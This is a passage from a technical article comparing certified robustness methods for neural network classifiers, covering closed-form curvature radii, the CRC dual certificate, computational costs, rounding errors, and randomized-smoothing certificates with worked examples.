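This does not contradict the proof. The first half of the proof uses only the quadratic bound at x0, so it also works with an anchored constant K(x0). It shows that some multiplier up to 1/K(x0) has a dual value of at least half the squared anchored radius. But this multiplier may exceed the global limit 1/K, and the Lagrangian may then have several local minima, so CRC is not guaranteed to find the global minimum that defines this larger dual value.

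The anchored closed form and the global dual certificate are proven lower bounds, so anyone who has both constants can compute the two bounds and keep the larger.

A comparison can also put the closed form at an unnecessary disadvantage by giving it the larger of −m and M while giving CRC −m, where m and M are lower and upper bounds on the eigenvalues of the margin's Hessian. Both methods can use −m, because the closed form, like CRC's positive multipliers, needs only a limit on downward curvature.

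### What the published experiments compare

In their MNIST comparison of curvature bounds, Entesari and colleagues label the two sets of radii CRC and CCRC. The extra C stands for "compositional", not "closed-form", though the same paper also presents a closed-form solution. Both sets of radii came from the iterative solver, so the comparison doesn't show whether the formula or the optimisation is better.

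Their CIFAR-10 results do not show which method gives the larger radius either. The main table compares curvature certificates with Lipschitz-based ones, on networks trained by different methods. An appendix compares curvature and Lipschitz radii on a single network. Neither comparison tests the closed form against the iterative solver. They present the closed form's advantage as being analytical and do not say that it gives larger radii.

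In their 2022 paper, Singla and Feizi obtained large gains after adding CRC to 1-Lipschitz convolutional networks. For one 15-layer configuration on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 36/255 rose by 4.24 points, from 62.75% to 66.99%. This increase does not measure what the iterative solver contributed, because the network changed too. The new version had a different pooling layer, and its final linear layer was replaced by a small nonlinear network trained with adversarial perturbations and a curvature penalty. The baseline used a certificate for linear final layers, but the closed form could have certified the same small nonlinear network.

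They also report that the new final layers often had very small certificates before they added the adversarial training and the penalty. A large K would explain this with either solver. If their code reported returned distances, the certificates would have been even smaller as a result.

Entesari and Fazlyab's later bound on changes in the Hessian concerns the inputs to a certificate, not the choice between the formula and the dual. No published experiment appears to run both solvers on the same network with the same K.

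### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Such an experiment would not need new software. Singla and Feizi link to their public code in their conference slides, *Second-order provable defenses against adversarial examples*, and Entesari and colleagues have also released their code.

The experiment should use the same trained weights and test images for both methods. It should compute each image's radius against every rival class, because a runner-up radius from one method is not comparable with a minimum over nine rivals from the other. For each pair of classes, both solvers should use the same global K. Entesari and colleagues' bound for the whole network must be multiplied by √2 before it is valid for every margin. The result may be looser than a bound computed for a single margin, so using it for only one method would bias the comparison. Anchored constants should be tested in a separate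 run, which would show whether the smaller K available to the closed form outweighs the dual's use of more gradients.

For the iterative method, the experiment should record √(2d*) and the returned distance separately, correct for any remaining gradient in the inner loop, and report how often the exactness test succeeds. Assigning a radius of zero to unfinished optimisations, as Singla and Feizi did in 2022, would make the results depend on the stopping rule as well as the quality of the certificate.

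In theory, the corrected dual certificate is at least as large as the closed form on every image, so the experiment would measure the difference between them. If the dual certificate were smaller on some image, this would probably be due to a poorly chosen multiplier, too few inner steps or a programming error. Reporting τ for each image would show how much the dual could improve on the closed form. Reporting the distance at which an attack succeeds would show how much of the gap between the closed-form radius and that distance the dual closed.

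The average gain would depend strongly on the networks tested. On a deep network trained without a curvature penalty, τ is likely to be in the thousands or more, and the two methods would give almost the same radius. With a penalty, the gain could be tens of per cent, and the iterative method might reach the exact distance in many cases. Results from only one kind of network would therefore be misleading about the other.

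## What does each method cost to run?

For a classifier with ten classes, the closed form takes about ten passes through the network per image, and CRC takes up to 10,800. Both methods also need the curvature bound K, but a global K only has to be computed once for all images.

### Passes through the network

A forward pass runs the network on an input and computes every class's score, which gives every margin. A backward pass goes back through the layers to compute the gradient of one margin with respect to the input, and takes about as many multiplications as a forward pass.

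The closed form needs one forward pass, shared by all rival classes, and one backward pass per rival class. Singla and Feizi's published limits allow CRC up to 600 gradient evaluations per rival class (30 multipliers with 20 steps each). Each evaluation needs its own forward and backward pass because each step moves to a new point.

| One image, ten classes | Closed form | CRC, at most |
|---|---|---|
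| Gradient evaluations per rival | 1 | 600 |
| Gradient evaluations for nine rivals | 9 | 5,400 |
| Forward and backward passes | 10 | 10,800 |
| Multiplications, four-layer MNIST network | 29 million | 31 billion |

CRC doesn't always reach these limits. Its inner loop stops once the norm of the Lagrangian's gradient falls below 10⁻⁵. At the input, this norm is ηb, which is at most b/K. For a four-layer network with K = 343,582 and b below 3.4, the loop stops before its first step, so CRC needs only one gradient evaluation per multiplier.

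Trying fewer multipliers also keeps the certified radius valid, though it may be smaller, because every permitted multiplier gives a valid lower bound. Ten bisection steps instead of 30 would take a third of the work and still narrow the interval to about a thousandth of its original length.

### Measured times

Singla and Feizi timed CRC on a CPU, certifying each image against one rival class. On sigmoid networks it took about 0.19 seconds for two layers, 0.5 for three and 0.8 for four. These times rise roughly in proportion to the number of multiplications in a forward pass (0.8, 1.9 and 2.9 million). They hardly differ between networks trained with and without the curvature penalty, so the timed code seems to have run most of its steps whether or not they were needed.

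The same table gives times for CROWN, an older certificate that bounds each unit's output above and below by simpler functions. CROWN took about 0.18, 1.6 and 4.5 seconds on the same networks. Singla and Feizi warn against comparing these times directly with the CRC times, because their CRC code processed images in batches and the CROWN code processed them one at a time.

Neither Singla and Feizi nor Entesari and colleagues report a run time for the closed form, but the operation counts allow a rough estimate. CRC would take about 7 seconds per image on the four-layer network to check all nine rival classes, or about 20 hours for the 10,000 MNIST test images. The closed form needs about a thousandth as many passes, so it would probably take about 7 milliseconds per image and just over a minute for the whole test set. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*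 reports milliseconds per input on a CPU for its Lipschitz check, which needs no gradients.

### The cost of the curvature bound

Singla and Feizi's bound for deeper networks needs the norm of each weight matrix. They compute each norm with 25 rounds of power iteration, and each round multiplies a vector by the matrix and by its transpose. Over all the layers, this takes about as much computation as 50 forward passes. The 45 pairs of classes share these norms, and each pair adds less than one further pass. The total is under 100 passes, less than 1% of the limit for running CRC on a single image.

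Entesari and colleagues analyse the cost of their layer-by-layer bound in ℓ2, counting one round of power iteration per norm. For a layer with n inputs, n′ units and n″ outputs, the multiplications are of the following order:

- The layer's own Lipschitz constant takes n″n + n″n′ + n′n, the same as running the layer forwards.
- The layer's own curvature constant takes n″n′ + 2n′n.
- The Lipschitz constant of all the layers so far takes a sum over every pair of earlier layers, because LipLT multiplies together the matrices between them.

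The last item is the main bottleneck in deep networks. If all layers have equal width, these counts total roughly 14 forward passes per round for six layers and 86 for 20. Entesari and colleagues use a GPU implementation of LipLT to reduce the time. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1 by design, this work is unnecessary and only the layers' own curvature constants remain to be computed.

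They also call the tighter, vectorised version of a layer's curvature constant a bottleneck. Its matrix has a row for every entry of the layer's Jacobian, so a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs needs about a million rows. For ordinary layers without a residual connection, they avoid this matrix by multiplying each row of the weight matrix by its length and taking the norm of the result.

Power iteration approaches the norm from below, so one round is too few for a certificate unless it starts from an accurate vector. Gram iteration is safe but takes more computation. Each round multiplies a matrix by its own transpose, which takes about a billion multiplications for a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, compared with two million for a round of power iteration. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* runs Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic, tracks the rounding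 error, and proves that the result never falls below the true norm. This is orders of magnitude faster than computing with exact fractions, as an earlier certifier did.

A K that depends on the input can't be computed once and reused for every input. Anchored constants require new matrix norms for each image. With 25 rounds of power iteration, these norms alone would take about 50 passes, five times as many as the rest of the closed form. Singla and Feizi's local bound for two-layer networks needs even more computation, because its five extra rounds of CRC raise the limit to 3,600 gradient evaluations per rival.

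### How fast the inner loop converges

CRC's limit of 20 gradient steps may be too low when the multiplier is close to 1/K. For a fixed η, let F(x) be the Lagrangian and x̂ the point that minimises it. The gradient of F at x_k equals H(x_k − x̂), where H is the average Hessian of F on the line between the two points. Since the step size is 1/(1 + ηK), the update gives

x_{k+1} − x̂ = [I − H/(1 + ηK)](x_k − x̂).

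The eigenvalues of H lie between 1 − ηK and 1 + ηK, so those of the matrix in square brackets lie between 0 and 2ηK/(1 + ηK). Each step therefore multiplies the distance to x̂ by at most 2ηK/(1 + ηK).

| ηK | Largest factor per step | Most error left after 20 steps | Steps that guarantee a thousandfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.03% | 18 |
| 0.9 | 0.947 | 34% | 128 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 90% | 1,372 |
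| 1 | 1 | 100% | no guarantee |

The bottom rows matter because the bisection moves towards η = 1/K whenever CRC's exactness test fails with a positive margin.

The inner loop can converge much faster than in the table when K is well above the true curvature. If the margin's downward curvature never exceeds K/10, the factor at ηK = 1 is at most 0.55, and 20 steps leave less than 0.001% of the error. Slow convergence is more likely when K is close to the true curvature, as on networks trained with a curvature penalty. These are also the networks on which the dual can improve most on the closed form.

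CRC also starts each inner loop from the last point of the previous loop. Successive multipliers get closer together as the bisection proceeds, so later loops usually start near their solutions.

### Why stopping early can be unsafe

An unfinished inner loop overstates the dual value, and the resulting radius may extend beyond the decision boundary.

For the margin 0.495 − 0.1x − 0.5x² at x0 = 0, with K = 1, the true distance and the best multiplier are both 0.9. After 20 steps from the input, x has reached only 0.595. The value of F there gives a radius of 0.905, which is invalid because the two classes tie at x = 0.9.

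The distance between x0 and an unfinished solution isn't a safe substitute. It is too short in this example, but it can be too long when a loop starts from the solution for a larger multiplier, because the loop may start beyond the boundary and stop before it gets back. Singla and Feizi's published algorithm returns its last point without checking whether the gradient reached the tolerance.

If a run stops before converging and ηK is below 1, the correction from the previous section still gives a lower bound on d(η). The correction subtracts ‖∇F(x)‖² / (2(1 − ηK)) from F(x).

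In the example, the gradient has a size of about 0.031 after 20 steps, and the correction is 0.0047. Subtracting the correction from F gives a radius of exactly 0.9. Computing the correction requires only the margin and its gradient at the final point, so it adds at most one gradient evaluation per rival.

Limiting η to 0.9/K keeps the correction finite and reduces the radius by at most about 5%. The dual is concave and d(0) = 0, so multiplying η by 0.9 leaves at least 90% of the dual value, and the radius is proportional to the square root of that value. For the margin 1 − sin x from the previous section, the limit lowers the dual certificate from 1.095 to 1.063. A limit of 0.99/K would reduce the radius by at most 0.5% but could require ten times as many steps.

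### Rounding errors

Rounding errors can make a computed radius too large even when the mathematics is right. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) exploited these errors by searching for adversarial examples just inside computed radii. They succeeded more than half the time on random linear classifiers, whose certificate is the closed form with K = 0. The success rate reached 23% for linear classifiers on MNIST and 15% for a neural network with a different kind of certificate. Rounding errors in the measured length of the perturbation may also have contributed to these figures. When Jin and colleagues required perturbations to be provably within the radius, the attacks still sometimes succeeded, but less often.

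Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius does not always work, because the error depends on the number of input features and operations. In some cases, Jin and colleagues still found successful attacks within the radius after subtracting 0.1 from it. They recommend interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. For the closed form, this means using the lower limit for γ and the upper limits for b and K, then rounding the result down.

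CRC needs interval arithmetic only for the final evaluation of the margin, its gradient and the corrected bound, rather than for all 600 gradient evaluations. The corrected bound holds at any point x and for any multiplier in [0, 1/K), so rounding errors during the search can only make the certificate smaller.

For both methods, this covers rounding in the certifier's own arithmetic, but not rounding when the deployed network runs on other inputs within the radius. Lower precision makes that problem worse. In the Lipschitz experiments of *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, counterexamples for normally trained networks appeared at radii of up to 0.009 in 16-bit arithmetic, compared with 0.000002 in 32-bit.

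### Using the formula first

To measure certified accuracy at a required radius ε, one can use the closed form to settle most images and run the dual only on the rest:

1. Run the network on each image and discard those it misclassifies.
2. Check whether γ exceeds bε + (K/2)ε² for every rival. If so, the image is certified.
3. Reject the image if its closed-form radius against any rival is below ε/√3, or about 0.58ε. The dual certificate is at most √3 times the closed-form radius, so it can't reach ε either.
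4. Run the dual for each rival that failed the check in step 2, and stop as soon as the corrected dual value exceeds ½ε². If it never does for some rival, the image isn't certified.

For rivals with a large τ = 2Kγ/b², step 3 can be stricter. At τ = 100, for example, the dual certificate is at most 10% larger than the closed-form radius, so it cannot reach ε if the closed-form radius is below 0.9ε.

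With the same K for both methods and enough inner steps, this procedure certifies the same images as running the dual on every image. The reduction in passes depends on how many images reach step 4. If 8% of 10,000 correctly classified images reach it, with two rivals each, the total is at most about 2 million passes, compared with 108 million if CRC ran on every image against every rival.

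## When does a closed form exist, and when is numerical solving needed?

The closed-form radius is possible because a single curvature bound, K, limits how fast the margin can bend downwards in every direction, and because K is defined in the same norm used to measure the perturbation. The gradient alone then determines the direction of the worst perturbation, and only its length remains to be found.

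If we have different information about the curvature, the radius may no longer have a closed form, but we rarely have to return to a method like CRC, which evaluates the network at hundreds of new points. Usually the radius is the root of an equation in one unknown whose other values we already have, and a computer can find it in a tiny fraction of a second.

| What we know about the margin | How to find the radius |
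|---|---|
| It never bends downwards | γ/b |
| K limits its curvature in every direction | The closed-form radius |
| K holds only within distance R of the input | The same formula, capped at R, and a search for the best R |
| A matrix limits its curvature direction by direction, ℓ2 | An eigendecomposition and one root |
| The same matrix, ℓ∞ | NP-hard in general, so a relaxation |
| Its Hessian at the input and how fast the Hessian can change, ℓ2 | The root of a cubic, after a relaxation |
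| It comes from averaging over Gaussian noise, ℓ2 | Two roots |

### Margins that never bend downwards

A convex function lies on or above each of its tangent planes. If the margin is convex, then g(x0 + δ) ≥ γ + ∇g(x0)·δ for every δ, with no remainder to bound, and Hölder's inequality gives the radius γ/b. This is the closed form with K = 0, although the margin need not be linear. It holds in every ℓp norm. It also holds when the margin has kinks, because the slope of any plane that touches the function from below at a kink can replace the gradient there. The result therefore covers ReLU networks whose margin is convex.

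In *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) build two-class classifiers whose output is a convex function of the input. Their networks use ReLU units and allow no negative weights between hidden layers or from the last hidden layer to the output. This makes the output convex because a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and applying ReLU keeps it convex.

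Only one of the two classes gets certificates, because swapping the classes reverses the sign of the margin, and a convex margin then becomes concave unless it is linear. Pfrommer and colleagues accept this limitation because many attackers push in one direction only, as when a spammer tries to pass spam off as ordinary mail.

Convexity also restricts what the classifier can represent, because the inputs it assigns to the uncertified class must form a convex set. To loosen this restriction, the network can first pass the input through a fixed feature map φ with a known Lipschitz constant L_φ. The margin is then convex in the features but not necessarily in the input. A perturbation of length ‖δ‖ moves the features by at most L_φ‖δ‖, so the radius becomes

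r = γ / (L_φ·b),

where b is now the dual norm of the gradient with respect to the features. For their hardest task, separating cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, they subtract the average colour μ from the image x and use the features (x − μ, |x − μ|). The Lipschitz constant of this map is at most 2 in ℓ1, √2 in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ∞.

The margin 1 − |x| peaks at x = 0, so it is not convex in x, but it is linear in the features (x, |x|). At x = 0, γ and b are both 1, and the ℓ2 formula certifies a radius of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, which is less than the true distance of 1.

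On four two-class problems, the ℓ1 radii of Pfrommer and colleagues were similar to or larger than those of every method they compared. Their ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii were comparable to the others but not the largest. Each certificate took 1.6 to 3 milliseconds, whereas randomised smoothing took about 2 seconds per image on the handwritten digits and nearly 2 minutes on 512 × 512 encodings of malware files. The method lost accuracy on hard images. Without the feature map, their cat–dog classifier reached only 73.4% accuracy on its own training data. They proved that some convex ReLU network classifies all of that data correctly, but left finding one as an open problem.

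The formula γ/b can still fall well short of the boundary. For the margin eˣ − 1 at x0 = 2, γ ≈ 6.39 and b ≈ 7.39, so the formula certifies a radius of 0.86, while the boundary is 2 away. The iterative method does much better on convex margins. Its limit on the multiplier, η ≤ −1/m, disappears when the lower eigenvalue bound m is zero, and finding the nearest boundary point in ℓ2 becomes an ordinary convex problem. The dual certificate then equals the true distance, as long as the margin is negative somewhere. In this example, η = 2 gives a radius of exactly 2. With a feature map, the same optimisation gives the exact distance in feature space, which we still have to divide by L_φ.

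If the margin bends upwards at a rate of at least m > 0 in every direction, we can set K = −m in the second form of the closed-form radius. In ℓ2 this gives 2γ/(b + √(b² − 2mγ)), which is larger than γ/b. If 2mγ exceeds b², there is no real root, so the margin never reaches zero.

### Curvature bounds that hold only near the input

Let K_R be a curvature bound that holds within distance R of the input. The certified radius is then the smaller of R and the closed-form radius with K = K_R. Without the cap at R, the certificate can be false. For example, the margin tanh(x) at x0 = 3 has curvature at most 0.14 within distance 1 of the input, and the formula with this K gives a radius of 3.75, but the boundary is only 3 away. Capping at R = 1 gives a certified radius of 1.

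A larger ball raises the cap but usually also raises K_R, which lowers the radius computed from K_R. Since that radius never increases with R, the best certified radius is where it equals the cap, and bisection finds this point. In the example, the two are equal at R ≈ 1.87, where K_R ≈ 0.56. The global K of 0.77 gives a radius of only 1.60.

Each step of this search needs a new curvature bound, which may take much more computation than evaluating the formula. Certified accuracy at a fixed radius ε doesn't require a search, because we can compute K_ε once for the ball of that radius and check whether γ exceeds bε + (K_ε/2)ε².

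### Different curvature in different directions

For two-layer networks, the matrix N of Singla and Feizi bounds the margin's Hessian from below, in the sense that ∇²g(x) − N never has a negative eigenvalue. The closed form and CRC use only its smallest eigenvalue, m. The full matrix gives a tighter bound on the margin:

g(x0 + δ) ≥ γ + ∇g(x0)·δ + ½δᵀNδ.

Suppose that γ = 1, the gradient is (0, −1), and N is the diagonal matrix with entries −4 and 0. The margin falls as the second coordinate grows, but only the first coordinate can bend it downwards. The single number K = 4 ignores this distinction and assumes that the full curvature also acts along the gradient, which gives a radius of 0.5. The matrix bound is

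1 − δ₂ − 2δ₁².

Among perturbations of length r ≥ ¼, this is smallest when δ₂ = ¼ and δ₁ = ±√(r² − 1/16). The minimum is ⅞ − 2r², which reaches zero at r = √7/4 ≈ 0.661. The worst perturbations at that radius are about (±0.61, 0.25), which lie between the direction of the slope and the direction of the curvature.

Minimising a quadratic function over a Euclidean ball is called a trust-region problem, after optimisation methods that trust a quadratic approximation only within some distance. The function may be non-convex, but the global minimum is still easy to find:

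1. Compute the eigenvalues λᵢ and eigenvectors of N, and the component cᵢ of the gradient along each eigenvector.
2. For a multiplier μ larger than every −λᵢ, take the perturbation whose components are −cᵢ/(λᵢ + μ).
3. Adjust μ until the lower bound on the margin is zero at this perturbation. The length of the perturbation is the certified radius.

The second step works because adding (μ/2)‖δ‖² to the bound makes it convex, and this perturbation is the global minimiser of the sum. If N has a negative eigenvalue, μ is positive, so no perturbation of the same length or shorter gives a lower value of the original bound. Raising μ shortens the perturbation and raises the bound, so there is at most one root, and bisection finds it.

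The example is a special case because the gradient has no component along the direction of strongest curvature. Lowering μ to its limit of 4 gives the perturbation (0, 0.25), where the bound is still 0.75. Adding a component δ₁ along that direction lowers the bound by 2δ₁². The bound reaches zero when 2δ₁² = 0.75, so δ₁ ≈ 0.61 and the radius is again 0.661.

When all the eigenvalues are equal, the radius has a closed form. In general, clearing the denominators gives a polynomial in μ whose degree is twice the number of distinct eigenvalues. With three distinct eigenvalues the degree is six, and no general formula in radicals exists for polynomials of degree five or more.

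Sharifi and Fazlyab solve a version of this problem in an appendix to find the largest output within a ball of fixed size. They note that a quadratic problem with one quadratic constraint has the same optimal value as its dual, even when it is non-convex, so bisection on one multiplier is enough to solve it.

The matrix certificate lies between the closed form and the iterative dual certificate. The true margin is never below the matrix bound, so using the bound in its place in the Lagrangian cannot raise the dual value. Sharifi and Fazlyab cite a result showing that the dual of the matrix bound certifies exactly the trust-region radius. The dual certificate for the true margin, with −m equal to K, is therefore at least as large as this radius.

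The matrix certificate requires much less computation than the dual, though. For tanh or sigmoid, N depends only on the weights and the pair of classes, so 45 eigendecompositions are enough for the whole MNIST test set. For each image and rival class, expressing the gradient in the eigenvectors takes about 0.6 million multiplications, fewer than a forward pass through the two-layer network. N is harder to obtain for deeper networks. Singla and Feizi, like Sharifi and Fazlyab, bound the Hessian of a deeper network with a single number, which reduces the trust-region problem to the closed form.

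### Boxes and ℓ1 balls

An ℓ∞ limit confines the perturbation to a box in which each coordinate can change by up to ε. If K is a single number in ℓ2, the closed form still applies once K is multiplied by the number of coordinates. Sharifi and Fazlyab prove that this gives the exact minimum of the quadratic bound over the box.

With a matrix N, the worst corner for the slope may not be the worst corner for the curvature, and finding the worst point for the two combined is NP-hard in general. This follows from the NP-hardness of maximum cut, the problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups to separate as many linked pairs as possible. If δᵢ is 1 for nodes in one group and −1 for nodes in the other, the number of separated links is the sum of ¼(δᵢ − δⱼ)² over all links. The negative of this sum is a concave quadratic, so it reaches its minimum over the box from −1 to 1 at a corner. An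 algorithm that could minimise any quadratic over a box would therefore solve maximum cut. The problem may still be easy for a particular network's matrix.

Sharifi and Fazlyab describe several ways around the problem:

- **Check the corners.** If N has no positive eigenvalues, as for the two-layer bound, the minimum is at a corner. A box in two dimensions has four corners, but one for a 784-pixel image has about 10²³⁶.
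- **Use one multiplier per coordinate.** The resulting dual is a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose unknowns must keep a matrix free of negative eigenvalues. It gives a valid lower bound on the margin, possibly with a gap, but bisection on a single number no longer solves it.
- **Enclose the box in an ℓ2 ball.** A ball of radius ε√n contains the box, where n is the number of coordinates, and the trust-region method applies to the ball. This is the relaxation that Sharifi and Fazlyab adopt.

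For the two-coordinate example above, these methods certify the following radii.

| Method | Certified ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|
| Four corners | 0.500 |
| One multiplier per coordinate | 0.500 |
| Enclosing ℓ2 ball | 0.468 |
| Single number K = 4, converted to ℓ∞ | 0.390 |

The multipliers lose nothing here because N is diagonal, so the problem splits into one-dimensional parts.

The ℓ1 norm is much easier than ℓ∞, because an ℓ1 ball in n dimensions has only 2n corners, each of which changes one coordinate by ε. If N has no positive eigenvalues, we can apply the closed form to each coordinate and take the smallest result. For coordinate i, b is the absolute value of the partial derivative and K is −Nᵢᵢ. This takes 784 square roots for a 784-pixel image. In the example, the two coordinates give 0.707 and 1, so the certified ℓ1 radius is 0.707, compared with 0.5 when one K is used for the whole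 matrix.

### Using the Hessian at the input

HITAB, the verification framework that Entesari and Fazlyab published in May 2026, combines the exact Hessian H at the input with their bound J on how fast the Hessian can change. With the sign convention used here, the bound on the margin is

g(x0 + δ) ≥ γ + ∇g(x0)·δ + ½δᵀHδ − (J/6)‖δ‖³.

This needs activation functions whose second derivative also has a bounded rate of change, so it covers tanh and softplus but not ELU. The method for computing J covers fully connected networks.

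To get a formula, Entesari and Fazlyab take the worst case of each term separately. With λ again the sharpest downward curvature at the input (or zero), the radius is the positive root of

(J/6)r³ + (λ/2)r² + br − γ = 0.

The left-hand side rises steadily for positive r, so the equation has exactly one positive root. The cubic formula gives this root explicitly, but a few steps of Newton's method are simpler.

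The cubic bound is guaranteed to be better than the quadratic bound only up to the distance 3(K − λ)/J, so HITAB computes the Lipschitz, quadratic and cubic bounds and uses the best one. The first two add almost no computation because the cubic bound uses the same constants.

Using K and J together is better still. At distance u from the input, the downward curvature is at most λ + J·u and also at most K. Applying the smaller limit at each distance gives a bound that is cubic up to distance D/J, where D = K − λ, and quadratic beyond it. In the quadratic part, the radius is again the closed form, with γ reduced by D³/(6J²) and b reduced by D²/(2J). If the result is below D/J, the radius is the root of the cubic instead. For tanh at x0 = 2, the cubic certifies 1.31, the closed form with the global K certifies 1.49, and the combined bound certifies 1.61. The combined formula does not appear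 in the HITAB paper.

The exact problem over a Euclidean ball can be solved numerically, although Entesari and Fazlyab say it "is generally intractable" and therefore take the worst cases separately. For perturbations of a fixed length ε, the term (J/6)‖δ‖³ is constant, so we only have to minimise a quadratic on a sphere. We can do this exactly with an eigendecomposition of H and one root found by bisection. If the margin bends downwards in some direction at the input, this minimum falls steadily as ε grows, and a second bisection finds the radius. Otherwise, the minimum may rise and fall, but we still only have to search over ε.

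The exact solution can certify a noticeably larger radius than the relaxation. If H is the matrix with entries −4 and 0 from the earlier example, γ = 1, the gradient is (0, −1) and J = 3, the relaxed cubic certifies a radius of 0.481 and the exact minimum certifies 0.616. The main extra work is the eigendecomposition, which HITAB's experiments already included as a way to find λ. For large images, the eigendecomposition would take a lot of computation because H differs for every input and every rival.

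Over an ℓ∞ box, the exact problem includes the NP-hard problem from the previous section as a special case, so in general it has to be relaxed. Entesari and Fazlyab's version for n coordinates multiplies the λ term by n and the J term by n^(3/2), and uses the ℓ1 norm of the gradient for b. For a 28 × 28 image, these factors are 784 and 21,952.

Entesari and Fazlyab report that solving the problem more tightly brought only modest gains for the extra computation. But all their experiments used ℓ∞ limits, and they suggest solving the ℓ2 optimality conditions numerically as future work.

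The experiments bounded the positions that a drone could reach over ten time steps, and none of them certified a classifier. The drone's controller was the same kind that Sharifi and Fazlyab used, a tanh network with six inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units. The baseline was Sharifi and Fazlyab's method, which uses the gradient and a local curvature bound. Both methods ran inside a branch-and-bound algorithm.

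| Tolerance | Method | Pieces | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Gradient and local curvature bound | 908,000 | 320 s |
| 0.01 | HITAB | 120,000 | 109 s |
| 0.001 | Gradient and local curvature bound | 1,613,000 | 555 s |
| 0.001 | HITAB | 435,000 | 531 s |

HITAB needed far fewer pieces, but each took about three times as long, and at the finer tolerance the total times differed by less than their variation between runs. Branch and bound also suits the cubic bound because it keeps shrinking the region, and the cubic works best over short distances. A robustness certificate must cover the whole distance to the boundary in one step unless it also splits the region.

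For networks with large inputs, Entesari and Fazlyab suggest estimating the extreme eigenvalue from Hessian-vector products. A certificate would need to account for the error in this estimate, because such methods underestimate how extreme the eigenvalue is until they converge, just as power iteration underestimates the spectral norm of a weight matrix.

### Classifiers smoothed with Gaussian noise

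Randomised smoothing limits curvature whatever the network's weights are. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation t to copies of an input x, and let p(x) be the share of these copies that the original classifier assigns to the predicted class. The smoothed classifier's prediction does not change while p stays above ½. The standard certificate uses only the value of p at the input and gives the radius t·Φ⁻¹(p(x)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

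The closed form also applies to smoothed classifiers, with p − ½ as the margin. Singla and Feizi bound the curvature by K = 1/t², and a direct calculation for functions with values between 0 and 1 lowers this to about 0.484/t². If p = 0.8 and the gradient is zero, the smaller K gives a radius of 1.11t, compared with 0.84t for the standard certificate. At the steepest gradient possible for this p, the same K gives 0.68t.

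Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that p and its gradient norm G can prove. They construct the worst possible original classifier, which assigns the predicted class to a slab between two parallel planes and another class to everything outside it. The radius comes from two equations, in which Φ′ is the bell-shaped density of the normal distribution. The first places the slab so that the gradient has the right size:

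Φ′(Φ⁻¹(a + p)) − Φ′(Φ⁻¹(a)) = tG.

Its solution a is the share of noisy copies that fall beyond the plane on the far side of the slab. The second equation moves the input towards the other plane until the share of the predicted class falls to one half:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(a + p) − r/t) − Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) − r/t) = ½.

Neither equation has a closed-form solution in general, but both are monotonic, so two bisections give the radius. When the gradient is as steep as p allows, a is zero, the far plane disappears and the result is the standard radius. The gain is largest when the gradient is zero:

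| Share p of the predicted class | Standard radius | Radius with a zero gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.25t | 0.68t |
| 0.80 | 0.84t | 1.27t |
| 0.99 | 2.33t | 2.58t |

Most inputs have a nonzero gradient and gain less. Levine and colleagues call this a fundamental negative result, because no certificate that uses only p and G can do better. A zero gradient rules out a single rival region on one side of the input, but two regions on opposite sides can cancel each other's effect on the gradient even when both are close to the input.

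In practice, having to estimate the gradient norm G removes much of the gain. The certificate shrinks as G grows, so a safe calculation needs an upper bound on G. (The paper's text calls for a lower bound, but its Theorem 2 gives an upper bound.) The number of noisy samples needed grows in proportion to the number of input coordinates. Even on MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, significant improvements appeared only with 10 million samples per image.

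Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues independently derived the same certificate in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020). They estimate that measuring the full gradient vector would take 10 billion samples for a CIFAR image and nearly a trillion for a larger ImageNet image. But the certificates need only norms of the gradient. An ℓ2 radius requires the ℓ2 norm, and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ radii also need one other norm. According to Levine and colleagues, the number of samples Mohapatra's estimator needs grows only with the square root of the number of coordinates.

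Levine and colleagues also propose dipole smoothing, which avoids the gradient. It tests noisy copies in pairs, x plus the noise and x minus the same noise, and counts how often both, one or neither keep the predicted class. If the errors are on opposite sides of x, no single perturbation can move towards all of them. The number of samples needed does not depend explicitly on the input size. The method gave modest improvements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, particularly with a million samples per image.

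The later paper *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) uses information other than the gradient, namely the Lipschitz constant of the original classifier and tighter confidence intervals for the class shares. These intervals must hold for all classes at once, which makes them wide when there are 1,000 classes. The paper narrows them by grouping the unlikely classes together.

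The gradient is more useful for regression, where a model predicts a number and the certificate limits how far that number can move. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, average a model's output over Gaussian noise and ask how far the input can move before the average changes by more than a tolerance a. If V is the variance of the output under the noise, then V alone gives a closed form:

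r = t√(ln(1 + a²/V)).

Adding the gradient norm G of the averaged output removes the closed form. The radius is then the solution of

√(V − t²G²)·√(e^(r²/t²) − 1 − r²/t²) + rG = a,

which Zhang and Frank find by bisection. For t = V = 1, a = 0.2 and G = 0.1, the radius rises from 0.20 to 0.46.

The gain can be this large because the tolerance is small and the radius is short compared with the noise. Over short distances, the variance alone limits the output's rate of change to √V/t, while the gradient fixes it at G, which may be much lower. A classifier's certificate usually covers distances comparable to the noise, where the gradient at the starting point matters less.

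Zhang and Frank tested a network that predicts the rotation angle of handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 degrees. They also used the known range of the output, which requires a small convex optimisation inside the bisection. The average certified radius over 100 images was 0.210 with the gradient, 0.090 without it, and 0.120 for α-smoothing, an earlier method. Each method used its best noise level, and the gradient allowed a much higher one. On a network that estimates people's ages, with a tolerance of six years, the gradient raised the average radius from 1.65 to 2.15.

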